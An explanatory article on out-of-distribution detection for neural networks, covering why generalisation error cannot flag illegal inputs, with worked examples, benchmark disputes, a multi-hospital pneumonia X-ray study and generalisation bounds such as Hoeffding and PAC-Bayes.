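# Out-of-distribution detection for neural networks, and why generalisation error does not identify illegal inputs

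## What makes an input illegal for a neural network?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a branch of machine learning that deals with inputs a trained model should not treat as ordinary. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training fits to examples. Once trained, it returns an answer for every input of the right shape. If it sorts photos into cats and dogs, it returns "cat" or "dog" even for a photo of an aeroplane. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Yang, Zhou and colleagues date the name "OOD detection" to 2017 and treat the field as closely related to several others, including anomaly detection, novelty detection and open set recognition.

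### The input check that a network lacks

Ordinary software handles this problem with a check. A function that computes square roots tests whether its argument is negative and, if so, raises an error. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, put the idea formally. A specification S assigns to every possible input (a list of n numbers) either an output (a list of m numbers) or an error value e:

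S: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ ∪ {e}

The inputs that have a proper output form the valid set V. All others are invalid and should produce e. A well-built program uses separate code to check whether an input lies in V, to compute the answer, and to handle errors.

A trained network N usually has only the piece that computes answers. It maps ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ, and nothing in its range corresponds to e. What its developers hope for is

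Pr(N(x) = S(x) | x ∈ V) ≥ 1 − ε,

which means that the network agrees with the specification on all but a small share ε of valid inputs. For an x outside V the inequality promises nothing. Nor does the network contain a hidden error branch. When Dola and colleagues fed 100 valid and 100 invalid test images to a small digit classifier, the neurons that the two sets activated differed by one out of 52.

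The word "illegal" is uncommon in this literature. Software testers write "invalid", and machine-learning researchers mostly write "OOD" (out-of-distribution), which refers to a different property. Below, an input is "illegal" or "invalid" if the system's designers never meant the system to return an ordinary answer for it.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a network that picks one label from a fixed list. Its makers split labelled examples into a training set, which they use to fit the parameters, and a test set, which they use to measure how often the network is right on examples it was not trained on. Both sets come from the same probability distribution, meaning a source that produces the same kinds of input in the same proportions. For the cat-or-dog classifier, the source might be the photos that pet owners upload to one website. An input from that source is in-distribution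 (ID), and an input from a different source is OOD. Test accuracy is an average over ID inputs, so it cannot identify a particular input as suspect.

Inside the network, the image passes through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The numbers in an inner layer, usually the last one before the output, are the image's features. Training tends to arrange them so that classes which are hard to tell apart as raw pixels become easy to separate. From the features the final layer computes one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that sum to one:

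pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax converts logits of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The aeroplane photo also produces two logits, and softmax converts them into cat and dog probabilities that sum to 1, leaving none for "neither".

### Who decides what is valid

For square roots, the test for membership in V can be written in one line. Nobody can write such a test for "photo of a cat or a dog", so Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it a label from the task's list. A picture of a car is invalid for an animal classifier, while a crudely edited picture of a dog stays valid as long as people still see an animal in it. This definition works well for images because people are good at labelling them. It would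 help less with inputs that no expert can label by looking, such as some raw sensor data.

Most measurements of invalid inputs come from software testing. Engineers find a network's weak spots with test generators, programs that alter or synthesise images until the network gives a wrong answer. Dola and colleagues ran three of them (DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic) against eight networks, four for MNIST, a collection of small greyscale handwritten digits, and four for SVHN, a collection of colour photos of house numbers. On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid. For DeepConcolic, every test was invalid. For DeepXplore on MNIST, the rate ranged from over 90% when it covered part of the digit with a patch to under 1% when it altered scattered small squares.

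These images were classified by a variational autoencoder, not by a person. This second network learns to compress and rebuild the training images, and it rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. The 42% is therefore the share of tests that looked unlike the training data, and it depends on which model is used to check them. Dola and colleagues found that at most 46% of DLFuzz's tests for any MNIST network were invalid according to the autoencoder, but 100% were invalid according to another model, PixelCNN++.

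People often accept inputs that automatic validators reject. Zhang, Keung and colleagues, in *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), showed 100 DLFuzz digits to human assessors, who accepted 92. PixelCNN++ rejected all 100. Average agreement with people ranged from 49% to 77% across the study's four automatic validators. Riccio and Tonella, who recruited 220 assessors and discarded images on which two assessors disagreed, found a somewhat higher average of 78%, but agreement was poor in some cases. Their two validators accepted 35% of DeepXplore's MNIST digits, while people accepted 81%, apparently because the generator left the background slightly off black, which never happens in MNIST and which people ignore.

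Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues followed this up in 2026 with *DEEPNAQQAL*. They argue that existing validators detect resemblance to the training data rather than validity, and they trained a network on human verdicts instead. Its verdicts matched people's on 98% of MNIST tests, 86% of SVHN tests and 96% of tests for ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes. The best competing validator on each dataset reached 83%, 79% and 95%. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5.1 reached 78%, 75% and 92% when given the image and a written definition of validity.

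The ImageNet figures probably overstate how well every method works, since most of the tests there are valid. In Riccio and Tonella's smaller ImageNet set, two validators that accepted every image averaged 87%. The new validator also lost much of its lead when Maryam and colleagues tried it on a generator they had left out of its training. It then scored 82% on SVHN, against 80% for the best competitor, and slightly less than the best competitor on ImageNet. This is expected, because a validator that learns from examples has its own training distribution.

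### Illegal, out-of-distribution and misclassified

Dola and colleagues suggest using an OOD detector as the missing input check. If the detector accepts the input, the system returns the network's answer, and otherwise it returns an error. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because illegal, OOD and misclassified inputs are not all the same. Whether an input is legal depends on what the designers built the system for, whether it is OOD depends on where the training data came from, and whether it is misclassified depends on the network.

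A training set of 100,000 pet photos might include three of hairless cats. A new photo of a hairless cat is legal, and it is also ID, since the source does occasionally produce such pictures. But a detector that looks for unusual inputs may well reject it because it is rare. The term "OOD" is used loosely here. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (Lust and Condurache, 2020) applies it both to inputs from the far tail of the distribution and to inputs that do not belong to the task at all.

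A network can also classify an OOD input correctly. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) imagine a cat-or-dog classifier whose training photos all happen to have a red pixel in the top-left corner. A new photo with a yellow pixel there is OOD, yet no one seriously expects a practical system to fail on it. The training data do not guarantee success, however, because a network that swaps "cat" and "dog" whenever the pixel is yellow would have fitted them equally well.

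Detectors can reject legal inputs. In Riccio and Tonella's study, a generator called DeepJanus redrew colour photos of house numbers from the SVHN dataset as black-and-white outlines. Of 100 such images, one detector accepted none and the other accepted one. The human assessors agreed on 76 of the images and recognised a digit in 46 of those.

Neural networks ordinarily make some errors on in-distribution (ID) inputs. The smallest MNIST network that Dola and colleagues used has a test accuracy of 98.66%, so it misclassifies about 134 of the 10,000 test digits. These digits come from the same source as the training data, so a perfect OOD detector would accept them all. Protecting against these mistakes requires a different tool, or at least a different score.

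Some illegal inputs look ID. Another generator, Sinvad, produced 20 images from the ImageNet class "pizza", and both validators accepted all 20. The human assessors agreed with each other on only ten, and judged that four of those showed no real-world object. The textures in these images are common in ImageNet, but they do not form a recognisable object. An illegal input can even be strictly ID if the training set contains junk, such as blank scans with random labels. An illegal input also cannot be "misclassified" in the usual sense, because none of the available labels would have been right.

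### Kinds of shift

Researchers distinguish two main ways in which new data can differ from training data. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, p(y | x), stays the same. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses photos of skin lesions marked with ink. The ink is new to the network but doesn't change whether the lesion is malignant. In semantic shift, inputs come from classes that were absent in training. Yang and colleagues give the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies.

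Researchers disagree about whether a covariate-shifted input counts as OOD. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, keep such inputs on the ID side, because a blurry dog is still a dog and the classifier should label it as one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists corrupted and restyled versions of ImageNet photos among the data a detector should catch, so by its standard a detector is right to reject the blurry dog. Yang and colleagues describe OOD inputs as those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize", which makes the answer depend on the application. For an ordinary photo app, that means new classes. For a medical classifier, it may mean any departure from the training conditions, so the same ink-marked photo could be legal in one clinic's system and illegal in another's. Here, OOD covers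 both types of shift, and legality is a separate question.

*OpenOOD v1.5* also proposes a formal definition and reports finding none in earlier work. A distribution is OOD relative to the training distribution if, for any share δ below 1, some region of the space of inputs and labels holds more than δ of the new distribution's probability and effectively none of the training distribution's. A car photo with the label "car" meets this condition for an animal dataset. The cat with the yellow pixel also meets it, although the benchmark's own practice would place that image on the ID side. The condition also applies only to whole distributions. If two sources overlap, nothing in a photo that either could have produced shows which one it came from. Anthony and colleagues instead use a working definition for each dataset, arguing that anyone who could fix an absolute boundary in advance would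 already have a perfect detector.

Two more labels, near-OOD and far-OOD, describe how hard the detection task is. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes such as aeroplane, bird and truck, photos of bottles and apples are near, and handwritten digits or plain textures are far. Sorting datasets by meaning in this way does not work for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so Zhang, Yang and colleagues sort them by how badly detectors do on them. Near-OOD data are therefore harder on that benchmark by definition. They place iNaturalist, a collection of nature photos, among the far sets, while *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists it as near. Near-OOD scores from two papers may therefore be for different tasks.

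### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. If higher scores mean more unusual inputs, the detector treats an input as OOD when its score reaches the threshold. Many papers use the opposite sign. Rejecting an ID input is a false alarm, and accepting an OOD input is a miss. Engineers can set the threshold from ID data alone, by choosing how many false alarms they will tolerate, or they can pick the value that best separates ID data from a collection of OOD examples. The second method depends on which examples they collect, and real OOD inputs may look nothing like them.

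In this invented example, a detector gives each of 100 cat and dog photos and 100 aeroplane photos a whole-number score from 1 to 5.

| Score | Cats and dogs with this score | Aeroplanes with this score | False alarms with the threshold here | Misses with the threshold here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 5 | 40 |
| 5 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 70 |

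Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Nearly every paper on the subject summarises this trade-off with two figures, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across all 10,000 pairs of one pet and one aeroplane in the table, AUROC is 0.89. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. In the table, that threshold is 4, and the detector misses 40% of the aeroplanes despite its AUROC of 0.89.

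FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", but papers differ on which inputs count as positive. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) treats ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. *OpenOOD v1.5* treats OOD inputs as positive. Taken literally, FPR95 would then be the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, which in the table is 50% rather than 40%. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, also treats OOD inputs as positive but sets the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass. Below, FPR95 always means the share of OOD inputs missed.

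AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how common OOD inputs are, but the share of rejected inputs that are actually OOD does. If one upload in 1,000 is an aeroplane, then among 100,000 uploads the threshold at 4 rejects 60 of the 100 aeroplanes along with 4,995 cats and dogs.

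## What does generalisation error measure, and why can it not flag an illegal input?

The generalisation error of a network is its expected loss on a fresh example from the distribution that supplied its training data. Write P for that distribution, which produces pairs of an input x and its right label y, and f for the trained network. A loss function ℓ gives each prediction a number. For a classifier, the simplest choice is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The generalisation error, which statisticians also call the risk, is then

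R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) is a random example from P.

With this loss, R_P(f) is the probability that the network misclassifies a random example from P.

The generalisation gap is the generalisation error, R_P(f), minus the average loss on the training set, so it can be small even when the error is large. Suppose half of all the pet photos show cats. A network that memorises its training photos and guesses on all others has a training error of 0 and a generalisation error of 50%, so its gap is 50 percentage points. A network that guesses on every photo has the same generalisation error but a gap of about zero.

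The loss on one input, ℓ(f(x), y), is either 0 or 1. R_P(f) is the average of these losses, so it doesn't show which inputs f misclassifies. A user also can't compute the loss on a new, unlabelled input, because that requires the correct label.

### What a test set estimates

Nobody knows P exactly, so developers estimate R_P(f) by the share of a held-out test set that the network gets wrong. With n test examples, this estimate is correct on average, and its standard error is √(R_P(f)(1 − R_P(f))/n). If the true error is 1% and the test set has 10,000 examples, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, so the measured error will usually be between 0.8% and 1.2%. The calculation doesn't use the network's size or design. The next section covers guarantees that use only the training data, which are much harder to get.

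Test error estimates generalisation error only for the distribution that the test examples came from. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) points out that a small test error certifies performance only on new samples from exactly the training distribution. Using the model can change the distribution of its inputs. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a lender whose model links Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender starts approving everyone in Oxfords, applicants have a reason to change their shoes, and the old test set no longer describes them.

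### Two networks with the same error

Suppose two networks, f and g, give the same answer to every input outside some region A. Inside A they may differ. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then

|R_P(f) − R_P(g)| ≤ P(A),

where P(A) is the probability that a random input falls in A. The proof takes one line. Outside A the two losses are equal and cancel, which leaves

R_P(f) − R_P(g) = E[(ℓ(f(x), y) − ℓ(g(x), y)) · 1(x ∈ A)],

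where 1(x ∈ A) equals 1 for inputs in A and 0 for all others. The difference between the losses is never larger than 1 in size, so the whole expectation is never larger than P(A).

Now let A contain only inputs that P never produces, so that P(A) = 0. The two networks then have the same generalisation error, even if f is right on all of A and g is wrong on all of it. A larger test set wouldn't distinguish them, since its examples would also come from P. Neither would training loss, cross-validation or anything else computed from samples of P.

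In the cat-or-dog case, A could be the set of all aeroplane photos. One network answers "cat" to all of them, another answers "dog", and a third checks its input and returns an error. If all three give the same answers on pet photos, they have the same generalisation error, so a developer who picks networks by test accuracy has no reason to prefer the third. In practice the third would probably score slightly worse, because it would reject some pet photos by mistake, if the developer counts those rejections as wrong labels.

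The argument proves that R_P(f) can't distinguish the good network from the bad one, but not that training tends to produce the bad one. The classifier whose training photos all had a red corner pixel would most likely still classify photos with a yellow one correctly, because training methods favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well. This preference is a property of the training methods and has to be established separately.

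Training sometimes favours the wrong function. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the player jumps over walls and gaps to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and by the end the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand wall. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand wall" produce the same behaviour on every training level, so no score from those levels could have distinguished them.

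### What a small error can hide

The region A doesn't need to have probability zero for this to matter. The errors inside A are part of the total, so P(A) times the error rate inside A is at most R_P(f). Dividing by P(A) gives

error rate inside A ≤ R_P(f) / P(A).

This table applies the inequality to a classifier with an overall error of 1% and a test set of 10,000 examples.

| Probability of the region | Expected test examples from it | Chance that the test set has none | Highest possible error rate inside it |
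|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | effectively 0 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 100 | effectively 0 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.005% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 90% | 100% |

A classifier can misclassify every input in a region that holds 0.1% of the probability and still have an overall error rate of 1%. The region adds only 0.1 percentage points to the total, so the error rate everywhere else can be about 0.9%. About ten of the roughly 100 errors on the test set would come from the region. An engineer who looked through the errors by hand might notice that ten of them were hairless cats, but could not tell this from the error rate alone.

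In the last row, the test set usually contains no examples from the region. Each test example has a 0.99999 probability of falling outside it, so the probability that all 10,000 do is 0.99999^10,000, or about 0.90. A photo app with a million uploads a day would still receive about ten photos from the region daily. The developers would need about 300,000 labelled examples to have a 95% chance of including at least one in the test set.

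### When the inputs come from somewhere else

Let Q be the distribution of inputs after deployment, and let p(x, y) and q(x, y) be the probabilities that P and Q give to an example. If p is positive wherever q is, the error under Q is

R_Q(f) = Σ q(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y) = Σ [q(x, y) / p(x, y)] · p(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y).

Replacing the ratio in square brackets by its largest value, M, can only increase the sum, so

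R_Q(f) ≤ M · R_P(f).

A change-of-measure inequality bounds a classifier's error under the deployment distribution Q by its error under the training distribution P, multiplied by the largest ratio of an input's probability under Q to its probability under P. Suppose night-time photos make up 2% of the training source and 40% of the uploads after deployment, and nothing else changes. The largest ratio is 40/2 = 20, so a classifier with a 1% error under P has an error of at most 20% under Q. The error reaches 20% if all of the classifier's errors are on night-time photos, because it then gets half of them wrong, and half of 40% is 20%.

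To apply the inequality to one photo x, let Q be a source that produces only that photo. M is then 1/P(x), and the bound on the error is R_P(f)/P(x). An error rate can't exceed 1, so with a 1% generalisation error the bound is informative only if x makes up more than 1% of what P produces. No photo is that common, so the inequality gives no useful bound on the error for a single ordinary cat picture, let alone a picture of an aeroplane.

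For inputs that P never produces, p is zero while q is not, so no finite M exists. Some assumption about how P and Q are related is unavoidable. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls it obviously impossible for any model to generalise to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to the training distribution. The next section covers other inequalities, which replace the ratio with a distance between P and Q.

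### Accuracy on the line

These are worst cases, and networks often do much better in practice. Miller and colleagues trained models on one distribution and tested each on that distribution and on a shifted one, using more than 3,000 models and 100,000 test-set evaluations in total. They plotted each model as a point, with ID accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other. Both axes used the probit scale (the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%.

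The points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For CIFAR-10.2, a new test set whose makers closely followed the original CIFAR-10 procedure, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. For satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98.4% among 162 models. On CIFAR-10.2, older methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as neural networks, and training for longer or on more data moved a model along the line. OOD accuracy was lower than ID accuracy but could be predicted from it.

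If better in-distribution (ID) accuracy reliably brings better out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, a developer choosing between two classifiers for a somewhat different setting should usually take the one with the lower test error. This is the best argument for taking generalisation error seriously outside the training distribution.

But each point on the plot is a model, and both of its coordinates are averages, so the line can't identify which inputs a model will get wrong. Suppose the line predicts 85% accuracy on shifted photos for any model with 95% ID accuracy. Two such models could each be wrong on 15% of the photos without sharing a single error.

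Predicting a model's OOD performance from the line requires the line's parameters as well as the model's ID performance, as *Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains. Fitting the line requires labelled OOD data, although the same line can then be used for later models. Some methods don't need these labels. One of them, agreement, uses how often different models give the same answer. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of such methods, agreement had a rank correlation with true performance of 0.979 on one shifted dataset and 0.926 on another. These correlations are high, but the benchmark scores estimates for whole datasets.

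The line doesn't apply to illegal inputs such as aeroplane photos. Miller and colleagues could test CIFAR-10 models on CINIC-10, a dataset from a different source, because the two datasets have the same ten classes. A cat-or-dog classifier has no correct label for an aeroplane, so its accuracy on aeroplane photos is zero, whatever its ID accuracy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which compares 56 models, reports that detection of out-of-distribution inputs improves with ID accuracy only up to a point and then gets worse among the most accurate models.

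### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also offer a simplified model of why the line appears. Each of two classes is a round Gaussian cloud of points in d dimensions, and a linear classifier has to separate them. The shift rescales the clouds and moves their centres in a random direction. Miller and colleagues prove that ID and OOD accuracy then follow a straight line on the probit scale, with deviations that shrink like 1/√d. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one direction the classifier uses, so the move barely affects the classifier. The proof fails if an adversary picks the direction after seeing the classifiers.

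So the line depends on the shift being mostly unrelated to the features the classifier relies on. That is a reasonable assumption when the CIFAR-10 collection procedure is repeated, but a poor one when the classifier relies on a spurious feature, one that correlates with the label in the training data but not elsewhere. *Accuracy on the Line* includes a case where the line fits poorly. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used for tumour detection, models with 95% ID accuracy had anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy on images from a new hospital.

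*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) shows the mechanism more directly, using detectors trained on data in which the link between colour and vehicle type varied in strength. When the setting for that link rose from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy for trucks rose by 4.2%, but the detection score for trucks on an unbiased test set fell by 21%. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, similarly found that label noise together with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated.

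*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the line seen in so many benchmarks to the benchmarks themselves. The paper derives conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, proves that the line disappears when these conditions hold, and finds that most leading OOD datasets still show it. If this is right, the line is partly a result of which shifts researchers chose to collect.

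A second explanation is that the linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy can hold across a whole dataset but fail on a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each one classified correctly. They then used an optimiser to search for the subset of a given size with the lowest correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. For chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images. On a subset of 55,000 it was −0.60, so models that did better on the training hospitals tended to do worse on those images.

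A search like this could produce a negative correlation by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subset using one group of models and measured the correlation on another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so general difficulty doesn't explain the result. When the two groups contained entirely different types of network, the effect was weaker but still present.

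The size of the problem varies a lot between datasets. The largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower was 77% of the chest X-rays, about half of a set of online comments, and only 6% of a set of sketches. In the NeurIPS version, Salaudeen and colleagues claim only that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of aggregation, which fits this spread better than the "often" in their preprint. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst one for 6–75% of the new data. That seems too strong, because the percentages appear to refer to the subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, and at −0.3 the more accurate models do only somewhat worse on average.

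The inversion also didn't appear in vision-language models, which connect images with text, when the researchers used them without any training on the task. The models' accuracies on X-rays from the training hospitals and on the selected X-rays had a correlation of 0.94. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of robustness, since both sets of images may be OOD for these models, or both may have been in their training data.

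None of this produces a usable input check, because the search requires labels to determine which OOD examples each model got right. A simpler, label-free search, which picks the images furthest from the training data in a vision-language model's feature space, consistently failed to find the problem subsets.

### A pneumonia classifier at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested this with real patients' data in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a network on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai together, and measured its AUROC for separating X-rays with pneumonia from those without. AUROC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on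 X-rays from Indiana.

The AUROC of 0.931 was accurate. The network had never trained on those test images, so this was not ordinary overfitting, and a user who kept drawing X-rays from the same mixture of the two hospitals could expect the same result. But the network achieved it partly by recognising which hospital each X-ray came from. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH, so ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital separately, where recognising the hospital could not help, its AUROC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

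A second network, trained to recognise the hospital, correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left and right, but most other parts of the image were also enough to identify the hospital.

Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the shortcut. They assembled training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

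| Pneumonia rate in training | AUROC on held-out X-rays from the two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai 5%, NIH 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The three networks ranked in the opposite order in Indiana from their order on the held-out test, so a developer who chose the one with the best test score would have picked the one that did worst there.

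The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval around the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Performance declined significantly from internal to external tests in three of the study's five comparisons. Networks trained at a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at that hospital.

Every X-ray in the study was a legal input, with a right answer that a radiologist could have given. The shift between hospitals was also easy to overlook. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish emergency-department X-rays from ward X-rays with 100% accuracy, and the two groups had different pneumonia rates (32.8% and 41.1%). The emergency department's scanners came from another manufacturer, and the archive stored their images with the colours inverted. Zech and colleagues discovered this only when they inspected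 the images by hand.

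## What does a generalisation bound add, and can one be computed for a single input?

The generalisation error R_P(f) of a network f on a distribution P is unknown, but a developer can use data to calculate an upper limit on it, called a generalisation bound. The error stays below this bound with a stated probability, such as 95%. The bound can be loose. If the true error is 1% and the bound is 40%, the bound is correct but the developer learns little from it. A large bound means that the calculation failed to certify the network, which may still be rarely wrong.

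### What a test set certifies

The simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent numbers between 0 and 1. Let R̂(f) be the share of n test examples that f misclassifies. For any t > 0,

Pr(R_P(f) ≥ R̂(f) + t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

To turn this into a bound, the developer picks an acceptable failure probability δ, sets the right-hand side equal to it and solves for t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

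R_P(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

For a 1% error on 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.0122, so the generalisation error is at most about 2.2% with 95% confidence. An exact binomial calculation lowers this bound to about 1.2%, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for the error count varying less between samples when errors are rare.

The 95% refers to the random draw of the test set. If many developers each drew their own test set from P, at most 5% of them would calculate a bound below the true error. The bound also requires that the test examples are independent samples from P and that nobody used them to choose the network. It is one number for the whole distribution, so a developer gets the same 2.2% for a clear photo of a cat, a hairless cat and an aeroplane.

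### What the training set certifies

A developer with no labelled data to spare cannot get a valid bound by putting the training error into the same formula, because training selected the network for doing well on exactly those examples. If a network memorises 10,000 pet photos and guesses on all others, the formula would put its error at 1.2% or less, when the true error is 50%.

Uniform convergence solves this by making the bound hold for every network that training could have produced. Suppose there are K of them. If each one violates its own bound with probability at most δ/K, the probability that any of them does is at most δ. Replacing δ by δ/K in Hoeffding's bound gives, for all K networks at once,

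R_P(f) ≤ R̂_train(f) + √((ln K + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The bound includes the term ln K because the network is chosen after looking at the training data, and for neural networks this term is huge. A network with one million parameters of 32 bits each is one of K = 2^32,000,000 possibilities. With 50,000 training examples, the square root is about 14.9, so the bound guarantees only that the error is below 1,490%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, since no error rate can exceed 100%. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) gives the example of a guarantee that the error is less than 200%.

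VC dimension and Rademacher complexity are two classical measures of how flexible a family of functions is. They can replace ln K in the bound, and they also cover infinite families. However, *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reports that the resulting bounds are often vacuous for modern networks too, largely because of the number of parameters.

The networks don't all need an equal share of δ. Suppose the developer writes down a binary code for each network before seeing the data, so that no code is the beginning of another, and let L(f) be the length of f's code in bits. For any code of this kind, the numbers 2^(−L(f)) add up to at most 1. Each network can therefore have a failure probability of δ · 2^(−L(f)), and the total is still at most δ. Hoeffding's bound becomes

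R_P(f) ≤ R̂_train(f) + √((L(f) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The penalty now depends on the length of the shortest description of the trained network, not on its number of parameters. Keeping the square root below 0.1 with 50,000 examples limits that description to about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. That is very short, but training can produce functions much simpler than the parameter count suggests.

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea to a random choice of network. The developer fixes a probability distribution π over networks before seeing the data, called the prior, and training then produces a second distribution ρ, called the posterior. In a common form, with probability at least 1 − δ,

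E_ρ[R_P(f)] ≤ E_ρ[R̂_train(f)] + √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)).

E_ρ is the average over networks sampled from ρ. KL(ρ‖π), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(ρ(f)/π(f)) over the same networks and measures how far training moved the posterior from the prior. If the prior favours short codes and the posterior puts all its probability on one network, the divergence is at most L(f) ln 2, and the result is nearly the compression bound.

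For ordinary networks, developers usually build the posterior by adding random noise to the trained weights. More noise lowers the divergence but also makes the network less accurate. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and its accuracy dropped to 67%. When they used only the noisy network's features and gave each image the most common label among its nearest training images, accuracy was still 84%. The last layer therefore seems to be especially sensitive to noise, which helps explain why bounds based on weight noise are often loose. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a network with 4.2 million parameters had a test error of 0.82% but a classical bound of 946.8%. The paper's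 own bound, which uses distributions over data instead of weights, was 8.8%.

### The best bounds so far

Göring and colleagues bound generalisation error without using the network's parameters. They split the training data into five parts and train a network on four of them. On the fifth part, they measure how often the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong and how often it disagrees with that network. On unlabelled images, they measure how often the four-part network disagrees with the final network, which is trained on all five parts. If the final network misclassifies an image, then either the nearest-neighbour classifier is also wrong on it or at least one of the two pairs disagrees, so the sum of the three rates, plus an allowance for sampling error, bounds the final network's generalisation error. For the best CIFAR-10 network, the rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, and the bound was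 12.4%.

This table compares their best bounds with the best earlier ones they list. The last column adds the 1.2-point margin from Hoeffding's inequality to the test error. The margin is the same for all three test sets because each has 10,000 images.

| Dataset | Best earlier bound | Bound by Göring and colleagues | Test error of that network | Hoeffding bound from the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
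| MNIST (digits) | about 2.3% (2021) | 2.6% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 17.4% (2026) | 12.4% | 4.3% | 5.5% |
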